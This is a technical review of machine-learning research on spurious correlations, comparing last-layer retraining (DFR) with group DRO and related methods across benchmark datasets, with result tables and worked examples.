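Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the scores that a network gave to whole images, to birds alone and to backgrounds alone. The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the other two. If the last layer adds nearly separate contributions from bird and background, retraining it can reduce one without disturbing the other.

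These networks all started from ImageNet weights, which already hold much of what is needed to recognize birds. On Waterbirds, DFR reached 88.7% worst-group accuracy with a feature extractor that had never trained on the dataset, but only 53.9% with one trained on Waterbirds from random weights. On CelebA, which has over 30 times as many training images, the extractor trained without any pretraining did better, reaching 85.0% compared with 73.1% for ImageNet features alone. The CelebA results are therefore better evidence that ERM can learn core features from a biased dataset.

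The Dominoes experiments also used networks without pretraining. Each image consists of two pictures, one above the other. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn and serves as the spurious feature. The bottom picture, which determines the label, is a 7 or a 9 in MNIST-MNIST, a coat or a dress in MNIST-Fashion, and a car or a truck in MNIST-CIFAR. The top picture agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. After ERM training, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the network's features on group-balanced held-out images to see how well it could decode the bottom picture.

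With correlations of 95% and 99%, the decoded worst-group accuracy on all three versions nearly matched that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. With a perfect correlation, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group, but decoding from them still gave high accuracy on MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion.

A control experiment weakens the evidence that ERM learns the core features when the spurious correlation is perfect. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on only the top halves of the images, then decoded the bottom halves from their features. This control reached 61.4% accuracy for cars and trucks, 92.1% for clothes, and 92.5% for the digits 7 and 9. Networks trained on whole images clearly beat it only on MNIST-MNIST, where they reached 99%. Features that separate 0 from 1 apparently also separate coats from dresses, so the high score on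 MNIST-Fashion is not evidence that ERM learned anything about clothes. On MNIST-CIFAR, networks trained on whole images did about as well as the control, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. They seem to have learned almost nothing specific to cars and trucks, which a new last layer could not fix. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to correlations below 100%, or to core features that are not much harder to learn than the spurious ones.

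A fourth dataset, ColorMNIST, has five classes of handwritten digits, each with its own color in most training images. It shows how the features deteriorate as this correlation between class and color approaches 100%. A small network trained on images without the correlation had a worst-group accuracy of 94.5%.

| Correlation between class and color | ERM (%) | DFR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
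| 90% | 66.0 | 92.6 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Up to 95%, the features lose little information about the digits, while the classifier's own accuracy drops by more than half. Above 95%, the features get noticeably worse.

### The DFR algorithm

DFR needs a training set of any composition and a separate set with attribute labels. In the main experiments the separate set is the validation set. The procedure has five steps:

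1. Train a network with ERM on the full training set. On the benchmarks this meant 100 epochs for Waterbirds, 50 for CelebA and 5 for the text datasets, without balancing or early stopping.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the rest and compute the features of every held-out example. Rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset by keeping the whole smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each other group.
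4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to this subset.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and use the average of the ten sets of weights as the new last layer.

For two classes, step 4 solves

minimize over w: Σ |wⱼ| + C × Σ loss(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where xᵢ now stands for the features of example i. The first sum is the L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The constant C sets the balance between the penalty and the fit to the data, and it is the only setting that DFR tunes. Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven values between 0.01 and 1. They fitted the layer on one half of the validation set, chose the value with the highest worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refitted on the whole set.

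The penalty is important because the balanced subsets are small. On Waterbirds, each one has 4 × 133 = 532 images, while a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, so many different weightings would fit the subset perfectly. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA. Averaging also helps. On CelebA, a single fit scored 85% and the average of three scored 88.6%.

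DFR works with any feature extractor, including one trained with group DRO, and it works well even when the ERM settings are poor. Across eight settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% for the ERM network and from 88.0% to 93.1% after DFR. Each fit is a logistic regression on stored features, so tuning takes far less compute than with group DRO, where every trial trains a whole network.

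### A worked example with two features

Suppose a network ends in just two features, each of which is either +1 or −1. The core feature reads the bird and agrees with the label in 90% of images. The spurious feature reads the background and agrees with the label in 95% of training images. Suppose also that the classes are equal in size and that, within each class, the two features err independently. With plenty of data, logistic regression without a penalty gives each feature the weight

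ln(share of images where it agrees with the label ÷ share where it disagrees)

On the training data, the bird has a weight of ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and the background has a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, so the prediction follows the background whenever the two disagree. In a group-balanced set, the background agrees with the label exactly half the time, so its weight becomes ln(0.50/0.50) = 0, while the bird's weight stays at 2.20.

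| Last layer fitted on | Weight of bird | Weight of background | Accuracy in majority groups | Accuracy in minority groups | Average accuracy on training mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training data | 2.20 | 2.94 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| Group-balanced data | 2.20 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The new fit removes the influence of the background, which lowers average accuracy by five points, but it does not add any knowledge about birds. Worst-group accuracy is still limited by how well the core feature predicts the label. If the bird feature agreed with the label in only 61% of images, about the level of the control on MNIST-CIFAR, no pair of weights could classify more than 61% of the worst group correctly.

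Real networks spread information about bird and background over many features, and some features respond to both. This makes the two harder to separate cleanly, and the result depends more on the penalty and the choice of data.

### Results against group DRO

Kirichenko and colleagues compared DFR with published results for other methods. One of these, Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), trains a network on the validation set to predict the groups of the training examples, then uses the predictions for robust training. The table shows each method's worst-group accuracy in percent and where it uses attribute labels.

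| Method | Labels on training set | Use of validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| Just Train Twice | no | tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| SSA | no | training and tuning | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group subsampling | yes | tuning | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| Group DRO | yes | tuning | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
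| DFR | no | training and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

DFR averages 81.5% across the four datasets, and group DRO averages 82.0%. The differences on CelebA and CivilComments are too small to rank the two methods. On MultiNLI, DFR trails by 3.0 points, well over the 0.7-point spread between its runs. DFR leads by 1.5 points on Waterbirds, but published group DRO results on that dataset differ by more than that, and Idrissi and colleagues got only 87.1% after an extensive search.

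As in the worked example, DFR had lower average accuracy than ERM, by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. Group DRO's average accuracy was higher than DFR's on CelebA and CivilComments and lower on Waterbirds and MultiNLI.

### Backgrounds and texture in ImageNet models

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. In one experiment, they retrained the last layer on images that combine an object with a random background. When the background changed, the retrained network kept its prediction in 92.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a network whose last layer was fitted on ordinary images. On images with mismatched backgrounds, the share of predictions that followed the background fell from 14.8% to 11.2%, so most errors of this kind remained.

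In another experiment they tried to reduce texture bias, the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify an object by its texture when texture and shape conflict. The original network followed the shape in 21.4% of such cases. Refitting the last layer on restyled images without the original textures raised this to 34.0%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training the whole network on the restyled images, which also changed its features, raised the share of shape-based decisions to 81.4%. Last-layer retraining achieved only about a fifth of that increase.

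### Which labelled data each method uses

In the main comparison, group DRO needs an attribute label for every training example and uses the labelled validation set only for tuning. DFR needs no attribute labels on the training set, but it fits its last layer on the labelled validation examples. DFR therefore uses fewer attribute labels in total and trains on more examples than group DRO.

Retraining only the last layer does save labels, though the validation sets are not always small. The MultiNLI validation set has 82,462 sentence pairs, 40% as many as the training set, and the CivilComments validation set has 45,180 comments, or 17%. A balanced subset of MultiNLI uses only 613 pairs from each group, but someone has to label far more pairs to find 613 from the rarest group.

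The extra examples matter most on Waterbirds, where the validation set has over twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set. Fine-tuning a whole ImageNet-pretrained network on only the balanced validation images gave 89.3% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. DFR scores about four points higher on both, so the ERM stage helps, but much of the Waterbirds result can be achieved with the validation set alone.

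Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled validation data should use it to improve the model, not just to tune it. This is sound practical advice, but it makes the benchmark a biased comparison of algorithms in DFR's favor, since group DRO might also improve if the validation examples were added to its training set. SSA is a fairer comparison because it uses the same labels as DFR. It averages 81.3%, scoring higher than DFR on CelebA and MultiNLI and lower on the other two datasets. DFR's advantage over SSA is its simplicity, since it trains one network and then a linear classifier.

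### DFR without the validation data

In their appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues describe two variants of DFR that, like group DRO, use attribute labels on the training set and use a validation set only for tuning. The first retrains the last layer on a group-balanced subset of the same data used to train the feature extractor. The second trains the feature extractor without the minority groups, then includes them in the balanced subset used to retrain the last layer.

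| Method | Data for the feature extractor | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR, main version | training set | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| DFR, same data | training set | training set | 90.2 | 80.7 | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| DFR, no minority groups | training set without minority groups | training set | 89.9 | 89.0 | 73.0 | 66.5 |
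| Group DRO | training set | training set | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

When DFR uses the same data for both stages, it does worse than group DRO on every dataset, by 1.2 points on Waterbirds and by 6 to 12 points on the others. The variant without minority groups roughly matches group DRO on the image datasets but is behind on the text datasets, by 4.7 points on MultiNLI and 3.4 on CivilComments.

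Removing the rarest examples from feature training raised worst-group accuracy on every dataset except Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the features. Once the network has trained on a rare example, the features of that example no longer resemble those of new examples from the same group. A last layer fitted on these shifted features learns a boundary that does not suit the test data. Plots of the Waterbirds features show the shift for examples the network had trained on but not for new ones.

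In the same comparison, a network trained with ERM on CivilComments without the minority groups classified only 8.4% of its worst group correctly, but retraining the last layer raised this to 66.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues also adapted the long-tail method of Kang and colleagues to the image datasets. The first three rows below show results for retraining the last layer with upsampling, and the last two show results for DFR. All figures are worst-group accuracy in percent.

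| Balancing | Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class upsampling (Kang and colleagues) | training set | 74.5 | 52.9 |
| Group upsampling | training set | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| Group upsampling | validation set | 89.2 | 67.7 |
| DFR | training set | 90.2 | 80.7 |
| DFR | validation set | 92.9 | 88.3 |

They attribute DFR's advantage over group upsampling to subsampling, but DFR also adds the L1 penalty, averaging and a different way of fitting the weights. On Waterbirds, DFR without the penalty scored 87.7%, below the 89.2% of group upsampling on the same data, so subsampling cannot explain DFR's advantage there. The case for subsampling is much stronger on CelebA, where DFR still reached 86.0% without the penalty and 85% with a single fit, far above the 67.7% of group upsampling. However, the upsampled layers were trained for only ten epochs, so it is somewhat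 uncertain how much of this gap comes from the sampling.

Retraining more of the network lowered worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it was 88.3% when only the last layer was retrained, 83.0% when the last block of layers was retrained, and 77.8% when all layers were trained from scratch. On Waterbirds, it was 93.1%, 90.7% and 35.6%, respectively. The balanced sets are large enough to fit a linear classifier but too small for the network to learn good features from scratch.

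### Splitting the training data

Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen developed a similar method at the same time in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022, published in 2023). They split the training set at random, train a network with ERM on one part, and retrain its last layer on the other, using examples that the network was not trained on. Only the second part needs attribute labels. They retrain with group DRO, whereas DFR uses a balanced subset.

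The methods in the first three rows of this table use the validation set only to select a model. The method in the last row uses half of it for retraining and the other half for selection.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO on the whole network, all training labels | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 | 70.5 |
| Group DRO on the last layer, new 30% of the training set | 89.6 | 90.6 | 77.9 | 68.6 |
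| Last layer retrained on data the network had seen | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Group DRO on the last layer, half of the validation set | 90.9 | 88.5 | 77.4 | 70.3 |

With 30% of the training labels, the method does about as well as group DRO with all of them. Much of its 3.6-point lead on Waterbirds comes from the choice of baseline, group DRO with early stopping, which scored 86.0%. In the 2019 experiments, the group adjustment raised that method to 90.5%. Nguyen and colleagues' own method scored 90.3% with the same adjustment. Results with other shares of the training set were mixed. Using 50% gave the best score on CivilComments, 71.0%, but lowered the MultiNLI score by 3.5 points.

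Retraining on data already used to train the network did far worse on three of the datasets because the network had memorized that data. On Waterbirds, the ERM network correctly classified every image in its own part of the training set, including all 38 waterbirds on land, but only 8 of the 18 waterbirds on land in the other part. Examples that the network already classifies correctly with a low loss have little effect on a new last layer, while unseen examples show which groups it handles badly. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the worst group after retraining was almost always one of the majority groups, so retraining can overcorrect.

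Their results help to explain DFR's deficit on MultiNLI. Both methods use labelled validation data there, but retraining with group DRO reached 77.4% and DFR 74.7%. Nguyen and colleagues compared three ways of retraining the last layer on the same features, with the new 30% of the training set:

| Retraining method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 87.1 | 85.0 | 67.0 | 56.4 |
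| Subsampling | 81.1 | 86.1 | 64.0 | 59.3 |
| Group DRO | 90.2 | 90.4 | 78.0 | 69.1 |

Group DRO was best on all four datasets, and on the text datasets the other two methods were about ten points or more behind. Subsampling probably scored low on Waterbirds because balancing the groups in that part of the data leaves only 18 images in each. DFR did much better with subsampling on the text datasets, so the penalty, the averaging and the larger validation sets probably matter there too. Still, the MultiNLI results agree with the earlier evidence that group size predicts difficulty poorly on that dataset, and they suggest that group DRO's flexible weights help even when it trains only a linear layer.

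Group DRO was less prone to overfitting when limited to the last layer. When Nguyen and colleagues used the same 30% of the training set to retrain the whole network with group DRO, worst-group accuracy was 79.8% on Waterbirds, 78.3% on CelebA and 75.1% on MultiNLI, between 3 and 12 points lower than with the last layer alone. On CivilComments the two were equal, at 69.1%. Retraining the whole network also required a search over regularization strengths, while retraining only the last layer worked with standard settings.

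## Testing whether group DRO learns better features

DFR can raise an ERM network's worst-group accuracy by retraining only its last layer, but group DRO might still produce better core features. Many researchers had assumed that networks resist spurious correlations because they have learned better features. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested this by fitting the same kind of new last layer to networks trained with different methods. The ERM networks then almost matched the group DRO networks, which should have stayed ahead if their features were better.

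### Design of the test

Worst-group accuracy depends on both the features and the last layer. To compare the features alone, Izmailov and colleagues used the validation data to apply DFR to every network. The resulting worst-group accuracy, here called decoded accuracy, measures how well a linear layer can predict the class from the features. If DFR finds an equally good layer for every network, any remaining difference in accuracy must come from the features.

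They compared ERM, class upsampling, group upsampling and group DRO. They tuned only group DRO for worst-group accuracy, choosing the combination of learning rate, weight decay and group adjustment C with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. This favors group DRO, so a finding of no difference is more convincing. Where worst-group accuracy declined during training, they tested both the final network and an early-stopped one.

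The test uses the four standard datasets, including the coarse version of CivilComments, and two datasets whose images look little like ImageNet photographs. The first of these two is FMOW, which contains satellite images from *WILDS* showing 62 types of building and land use. Its groups are five world regions, regardless of class. Europe supplies 45% of the training images, and Africa and Oceania about 2% each. The training images were taken before 2016, and the validation and test images were taken later.

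The second is CXR-14, a set of chest X-rays in which the classifier must detect a collapsed lung. Many of the sick patients already have a chest drain, which treats the condition, so a classifier can detect the drain instead of the disease. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. The AUC is computed separately for sick patients with and without a drain, and the worst group is the one with the lower AUC. The training images have no labels for drains, so Izmailov and colleagues could not use group DRO or group upsampling. They also had no healthy patients with drains, so they fitted the new last layer on all the validation images without balancing.

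### Accuracy with the original and new last layers

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, or worst-group AUC for the chest X-rays. "Final" means the network at the end of training.

| Training method | Last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | Chest X-rays | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | original | 68.9 | 44.0 | 31.4 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 61.0 |
| ERM | new | 91.1 | 89.4 | 41.6 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 78.8 |
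| Class upsampling, final | original | 65.4 | 46.1 | 30.5 | 71.3 | 68.0 | 63.4 |
| Class upsampling, final | new | 90.4 | 88.3 | 40.9 | 72.5 | 72.2 | 78.5 |
| Group upsampling, final | original | 67.7 | 49.1 | 31.2 | – | 62.0 | 73.5 |
| Group upsampling, final | new | 91.3 | 85.4 | 41.1 | – | 71.6 | 79.3 |
| Group DRO, final | original | 68.5 | 66.3 | 30.2 | – | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Group DRO, final | new | 88.2 | 90.4 | 40.3 | – | 71.8 | 80.2 |
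| Group DRO, early-stopped | original | 90.7 | 90.6 | 33.1 | – | 73.5 | 80.4 |
| Group DRO, early-stopped | new | 89.9 | 91.1 | 42.5 | – | 73.3 | 77.3 |

On Waterbirds, early-stopped group DRO beat ERM by 21.8 points with the original last layers, but ERM was ahead by 1.2 points with the new ones. Across the five datasets with results for both methods, group DRO's average lead shrank from 19.1 points to 0.1. With the new last layers, none of the robust training methods beat ERM by more than one or two points on any dataset. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that group DRO works mainly by weighting the features better in the last layer.

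The evidence is strongest on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, where group DRO's initial lead of 19 to 47 points disappeared. FMOW provides little evidence because group DRO initially led by only 1.7 points there. The new last layer raised every method's score on FMOW by about ten points. Izmailov and colleagues attribute such gains to the validation images coming from the same period as the test images.

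MultiNLI matters most for group DRO because it is the one standard dataset where group DRO clearly beats the balancing methods. Group DRO reached only 73.5% worst-group accuracy here, compared with about 78% in earlier studies, so this experiment did not test the best group DRO features. However, ERM's features are also good enough for the higher score, since Nguyen and colleagues reached 77.9% by retraining only the last layer of an ERM network with group DRO, although DFR does not find a last layer that performs as well.

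The CivilComments results also show that DFR can miss a better last layer. Early-stopped group DRO scored 80.4% with its original last layer and 77.3% with the one retrained by DFR, although both are linear classifiers on the same features. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that DFR may not find the best linear classifier. Their test can therefore rule out large differences between features, but not differences of two or three points. They also don't report how much group DRO's results varied between runs on FMOW, MultiNLI or CivilComments.

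### Replacing the last layer of group DRO networks

If group DRO has already found a good last layer, replacing it should bring no improvement. Izmailov and colleagues tested this on many group DRO runs for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, and a new last layer did not improve the best runs. It did, however, raise the worst-group accuracy of the final networks from 68.5% to 88.2% on Waterbirds and from 66.3% to 90.4% on CelebA.

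This suggests that early stopping mainly protects the last layer. On Waterbirds, it raised group DRO's accuracy with the original layer by 22.2 points but its decoded accuracy by only 1.7. On CelebA, the gains were 24.3 and 0.7 points. Late in training, the last layer seems to put more weight on the spurious features, while the information about the core features remains. When to stop therefore matters much less to a developer who plans to refit the last layer on balanced held-out data. With ERM, five epochs were enough for nearly the best decoded accuracy on every dataset, and longer training did no harm.

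Group upsampling on CelebA is an exception. Its decoded accuracy was 89.8% with early stopping but 85.4% at the end of training, so training for a long time on the same few blond men probably damaged the features as well. On Waterbirds, the decoded accuracy of group DRO also fell during training, though much less than its accuracy with the original layer.

The results for the final networks trained with group upsampling are consistent with the theory that reweighting loses its effect once a network fits all its training data. With their original last layer, these networks scored 67.7% on Waterbirds and 49.1% on CelebA, close to ERM's 68.9% and 44.0%.

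Izmailov and colleagues also varied the weight decay in ERM training. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy with the original last layer, about five points below the best setting, but the highest decoded accuracy. On MultiNLI, a decay strength of 1 raised decoded accuracy only from 73.8% to 74.6%, and a strength of 3 cut it to 66.0%. FMOW was the only dataset where some weight decay clearly improved the features. The very strong weight decay in the original group DRO experiments may therefore have helped mostly by improving the last layer, but these runs used ERM and do not test that directly.

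Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, could make the features worse. MixUp, which blends pairs of images, lowered decoded accuracy on FMOW from 42% to 30%. Erasing random blocks of the image lowered decoded accuracy on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that this makes the network rely more on the background, because a block is more likely to hide the whole bird than the whole background.

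This does not mean that ERM plus a new last layer can replace group DRO on the same data. Group DRO fits its last layer using only the training set, whereas the new layers in this test were fitted on validation examples that the network had not trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that DFR does worse than group DRO when it reuses the training data, probably because the ERM network has memorized the rare training examples. Group DRO with strong regularization or early stopping probably limits this memorization. That would be an advantage in the features, but decoded accuracy cannot detect it because the new layers are fitted on held-out examples.

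### The contribution of pretraining

All the main experiments started from pretrained networks, which may already have learned some of the core features before training on the benchmark. To measure how many, Izmailov and colleagues fitted new last layers to networks that had never been trained on the target dataset.

On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 with unchanged ImageNet weights had a decoded accuracy of 88.2%. ERM training on Waterbirds raised this to 92.9%, while group DRO usually reaches about 91% with the same network. ConvNeXt Large, a stronger convolutional network, was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger version of ImageNet whose classes include many of the bird species in Waterbirds. It reached 94.0% without training on Waterbirds and 94.3% with it. Izmailov and colleagues therefore warn against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining.

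Izmailov and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 on each image dataset from different starting weights. The next table gives their decoded accuracy in percent (AUC for chest X-rays). Supervised pretraining uses the ImageNet labels, and self-supervised pretraining uses only the images.

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMOW | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56 | 86 | 28 | 69 |
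| Supervised pretraining | 94 | 88 | 44 | 73 |
| Self-supervised pretraining, three methods | 85–89 | 87–89 | 40–45 | 68–74 |

Supervised pretraining added 38 points on Waterbirds but only 2 on CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images. It still added 16 points on FMOW, which has about 16 times as many images as Waterbirds, so the amount of training data doesn't fully explain the difference. However, FMOW's images are split among 62 classes, which leaves fewer per class than in Waterbirds.

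Training on the target data improved the features of every network on CelebA, FMOW and the chest X-rays. But a very large ConvNeXt reached 88.3% on CelebA without training on it, not far below the 92.2% of the best trained network. Strong pretraining can therefore replace much of what a network would learn from CelebA.

On MultiNLI, both pretraining and training on the target data were essential. The table below gives worst-group accuracy in percent for two sizes each of BERT and DeBERTa, a later text model.

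| Network | ERM, original last layer | New last layer, no training on MultiNLI | New last layer, after ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 66.1 | 37.4 | 73.8 |
| BERT-Large | 70.6 | 34.4 | 76.6 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 80.4 | 58.5 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 81.2 | 61.8 | 84.8 |

BERT's pretrained features alone were little better than guessing among MultiNLI's three classes. A BERT-Base trained on MultiNLI from random weights reached a decoded accuracy of only 45.4%. ERM must therefore have built many of the features that the new last layer used, starting from the pretrained ones.

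DeBERTa-Base trained with plain ERM reached 80.4%, compared with the usual 78% or so for BERT-Base trained with group DRO, so switching to the better pretrained network helped more than switching to group DRO. Retraining the last layer also helped DeBERTa-Base less, adding 1.9 points compared with 7.7 for BERT-Base.

### Differences between architectures

Izmailov and colleagues repeated the test with 78 trained networks on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA, and 40 on each of the other image datasets. On Waterbirds and CelebA, decoded accuracy rose almost linearly with the ERM network's average accuracy. Each extra point of average accuracy corresponded to about four more points of decoded accuracy on Waterbirds and almost five on CelebA. The relationship was weaker on FMOW and nearly absent on the chest X-rays.

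The chest X-rays probably differ because the drain does not mislead a model the way a background in Waterbirds does. No healthy patients in the data have drains, so relying on the drain does not necessarily reduce accuracy on any other group. The original last layer may already have weighted the features well.

The best networks reached a decoded accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on FMOW. The best entry on the public FMOW leaderboard at the time reached 47.6%, but standard entries do not fit any part of the network on validation data. Convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, did not differ consistently.

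The stronger architectures were often pretrained on more data, so these experiments do not cleanly separate the effects of architecture and data. Yang and colleagues provide evidence that the data matters, since worst-group accuracy in their benchmark rose consistently when they moved from the standard ImageNet to a larger version and then to a still larger image collection. Like Izmailov and colleagues, they found that supervised pretraining usually worked better than self-supervised.

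### Equal decoded accuracy does not mean equal features

Two networks can have the same decoded accuracy even if their features differ in other ways. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) measured such differences on handwritten digits whose color correlates with the class. It computed the distance between the features of examples from the same class but different groups, and used mutual information to measure how much the features reveal about the class and about the color. As the correlation got stronger, ERM features revealed more about the color and less about the class, while JTT features continued to reveal much more about the class. Robust training can therefore change the features as well as the last layer.

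ERM features can still support high worst-group accuracy with a suitable last layer. In the same experiments, when 99.5% of the digits had the color of their class, worst-group accuracy was 0% for ERM and 78.5% for group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 80.4% by applying DFR to ERM features on similar digits with the same correlation. A linear layer only needs some direction in the features that separates the classes in every group, even if most of the variation comes from color.

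CelebA shows the same contrast. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) divided ERM features into clusters and found that the clusters matched spurious attributes even better than classes. Yet Izmailov and colleagues reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy with a retrained last layer. Such a layer may still partly use the spurious feature, since Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that DFR keeps some features that respond to both core and spurious parts of an image (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*).

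Yang and colleagues separated features from the last layer in another way, by training each part with and without balancing and comparing worst-group accuracy with that of ERM. On datasets dominated by spurious correlations, balancing during feature training lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.3 points, while balancing the last layer raised it by 8.1. For class imbalance, the changes were −0.2 and +11.9 points. For attribute imbalance, balancing during feature training added 1.1 points and balancing the last layer added nothing. Neither helped when the test data contained attributes absent from training.

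Yang and colleagues conclude from this that ERM features are good enough only for certain kinds of shift. The evidence on attribute imbalance is thin, since 1.1 points is a small gain. They balanced classes whenever attribute labels were unavailable, which is the default in their benchmark. The classes in MultiNLI, one of the attribute-imbalance datasets, are already equal in size, so class balancing could hardly have improved the last layer. Izmailov and colleagues gained 5.1 points on MultiNLI with group balancing.

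### When a new last layer cannot recover the core features

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network in which ERM quickly learns the spurious feature while the core feature barely changes from its initial state. If that initial state contains little information about the core feature, a new last layer can make little use of it. A pretrained network may start with much more of this information, which helps reconcile the theorem with the benchmark results.

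Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *Freeze then Train*, show that noise matters too. In their model, the label y equals a core signal s plus noise with variance c². During training, the spurious feature z equals y plus noise with variance v². At test time, z is only noise. The best predictor on the training data is a mixture of the two:

α × s + (1 − α) × z, where α = v² / (c² + v²)

The noisier the core signal, the smaller its share α. A simplified case shows why this limits a new last layer:

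1. Suppose the network has compressed everything into this one mixture. A new last layer can then only rescale it.
2. To restore the core signal to full strength, the layer must multiply the mixture by 1/α.
3. This also multiplies the spurious part, which now has a weight of (1 − α)/α = c²/v².
4. At test time the spurious part is pure noise, so the expected squared error becomes c² × (1 + c²/v²). The lowest possible error is c².

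Full rescaling makes the error 25% higher than the minimum if the spurious noise has twice the standard deviation of the core noise, and five times the minimum if the ratio is reversed. In that case, the best new layer would rescale less, leaving the core signal weaker. Ye and colleagues prove that, for two-layer linear networks after long training, the factor 1 + c²/v² is an upper limit when the core noise is smaller, and that the error stays far above the minimum when the core noise is much larger.

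They tested the prediction with ImageNet-pretrained networks on the Dominoes images, which combine a core picture with a spurious one. Compared with leaving the pretrained features unchanged, ERM training made a retrained last layer more accurate when the core picture was less noisy than the spurious one, and less accurate when the core picture was noisier.

Waterbirds is a favorable case because the bird always determines the label, while the background is wrong for 5% of the training images. In a medical dataset with unreliable diagnoses and a clearly visible hospital marker, the core feature could easily be noisier than the spurious one. Ye and colleagues propose freezing some features learned without labels, then training the rest with ERM. On their three spurious-correlation datasets, this method beat others by up to 4.5, 0.4 and 9 points. They compared it with ERM, JTT and two other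 methods, which leaves open whether group DRO would also preserve noisy core features better than ERM.

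## Last-layer retraining without group-balanced data

DFR can often correct a biased network by retraining only its last layer, but it does this on held-out data with equal groups, which requires attribute labels. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, reported that retraining on a small, class-balanced part of the ordinary training set could achieve much of the same improvement. They called this a "free lunch" because it needed no extra data or labels. The result was puzzling because the held-out part has the same group imbalance that biased the network. In December 2025 Hill and colleagues, who included two of the 2023 researchers, concluded that the gains come mainly from better group balance.

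### The "free lunch" experiment

The idea came from a test of how much worst-group data DFR needs. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar started with held-out data containing equal numbers from each group, then replaced more and more of the worst group with other examples of the same class, keeping the total size and class balance the same. On CelebA, the starting set had 92 photographs from each group, so keeping a quarter of the blond men meant 23 blond men and 161 blond women.

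Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 88.7% with equal groups, 78.2% with a quarter of the blond men, and 61.1% with only about two of them. Even 61.1% is 17 points above plain ERM, so equal classes help considerably on their own. On CivilComments, equal classes accounted for nearly the whole gain. Accuracy there was 75.3% with 2.5% of the worst-group examples, compared with 76.1% for equal groups and 63.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, however, accuracy fell to 53.5% with hardly any images from the two minority groups, far below ERM's 72.4%.

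These results suggested a procedure that uses no attribute labels at all, even for tuning:

1. Split the training set at random into 95% and 5%.
2. Train the whole network on the larger part with class upsampling.
3. Freeze the feature extractor and retrain the last layer on the smaller part, again with class upsampling.

The baseline is a network trained on the full training set with class upsampling. The paper has two tables with results for the split, and they disagree. The table below shows both, with worst-group accuracy in percent:

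| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class upsampling, full training set | 72.6 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 67.4 |
| Last layer retrained on data the network had seen | 71.0 | 66.9 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| Last layer retrained on held-out data, first table | 77.4 | 73.0 | 77.9 | 63.0 |
| Last layer retrained on held-out data, second table | 72.4 | 74.1 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

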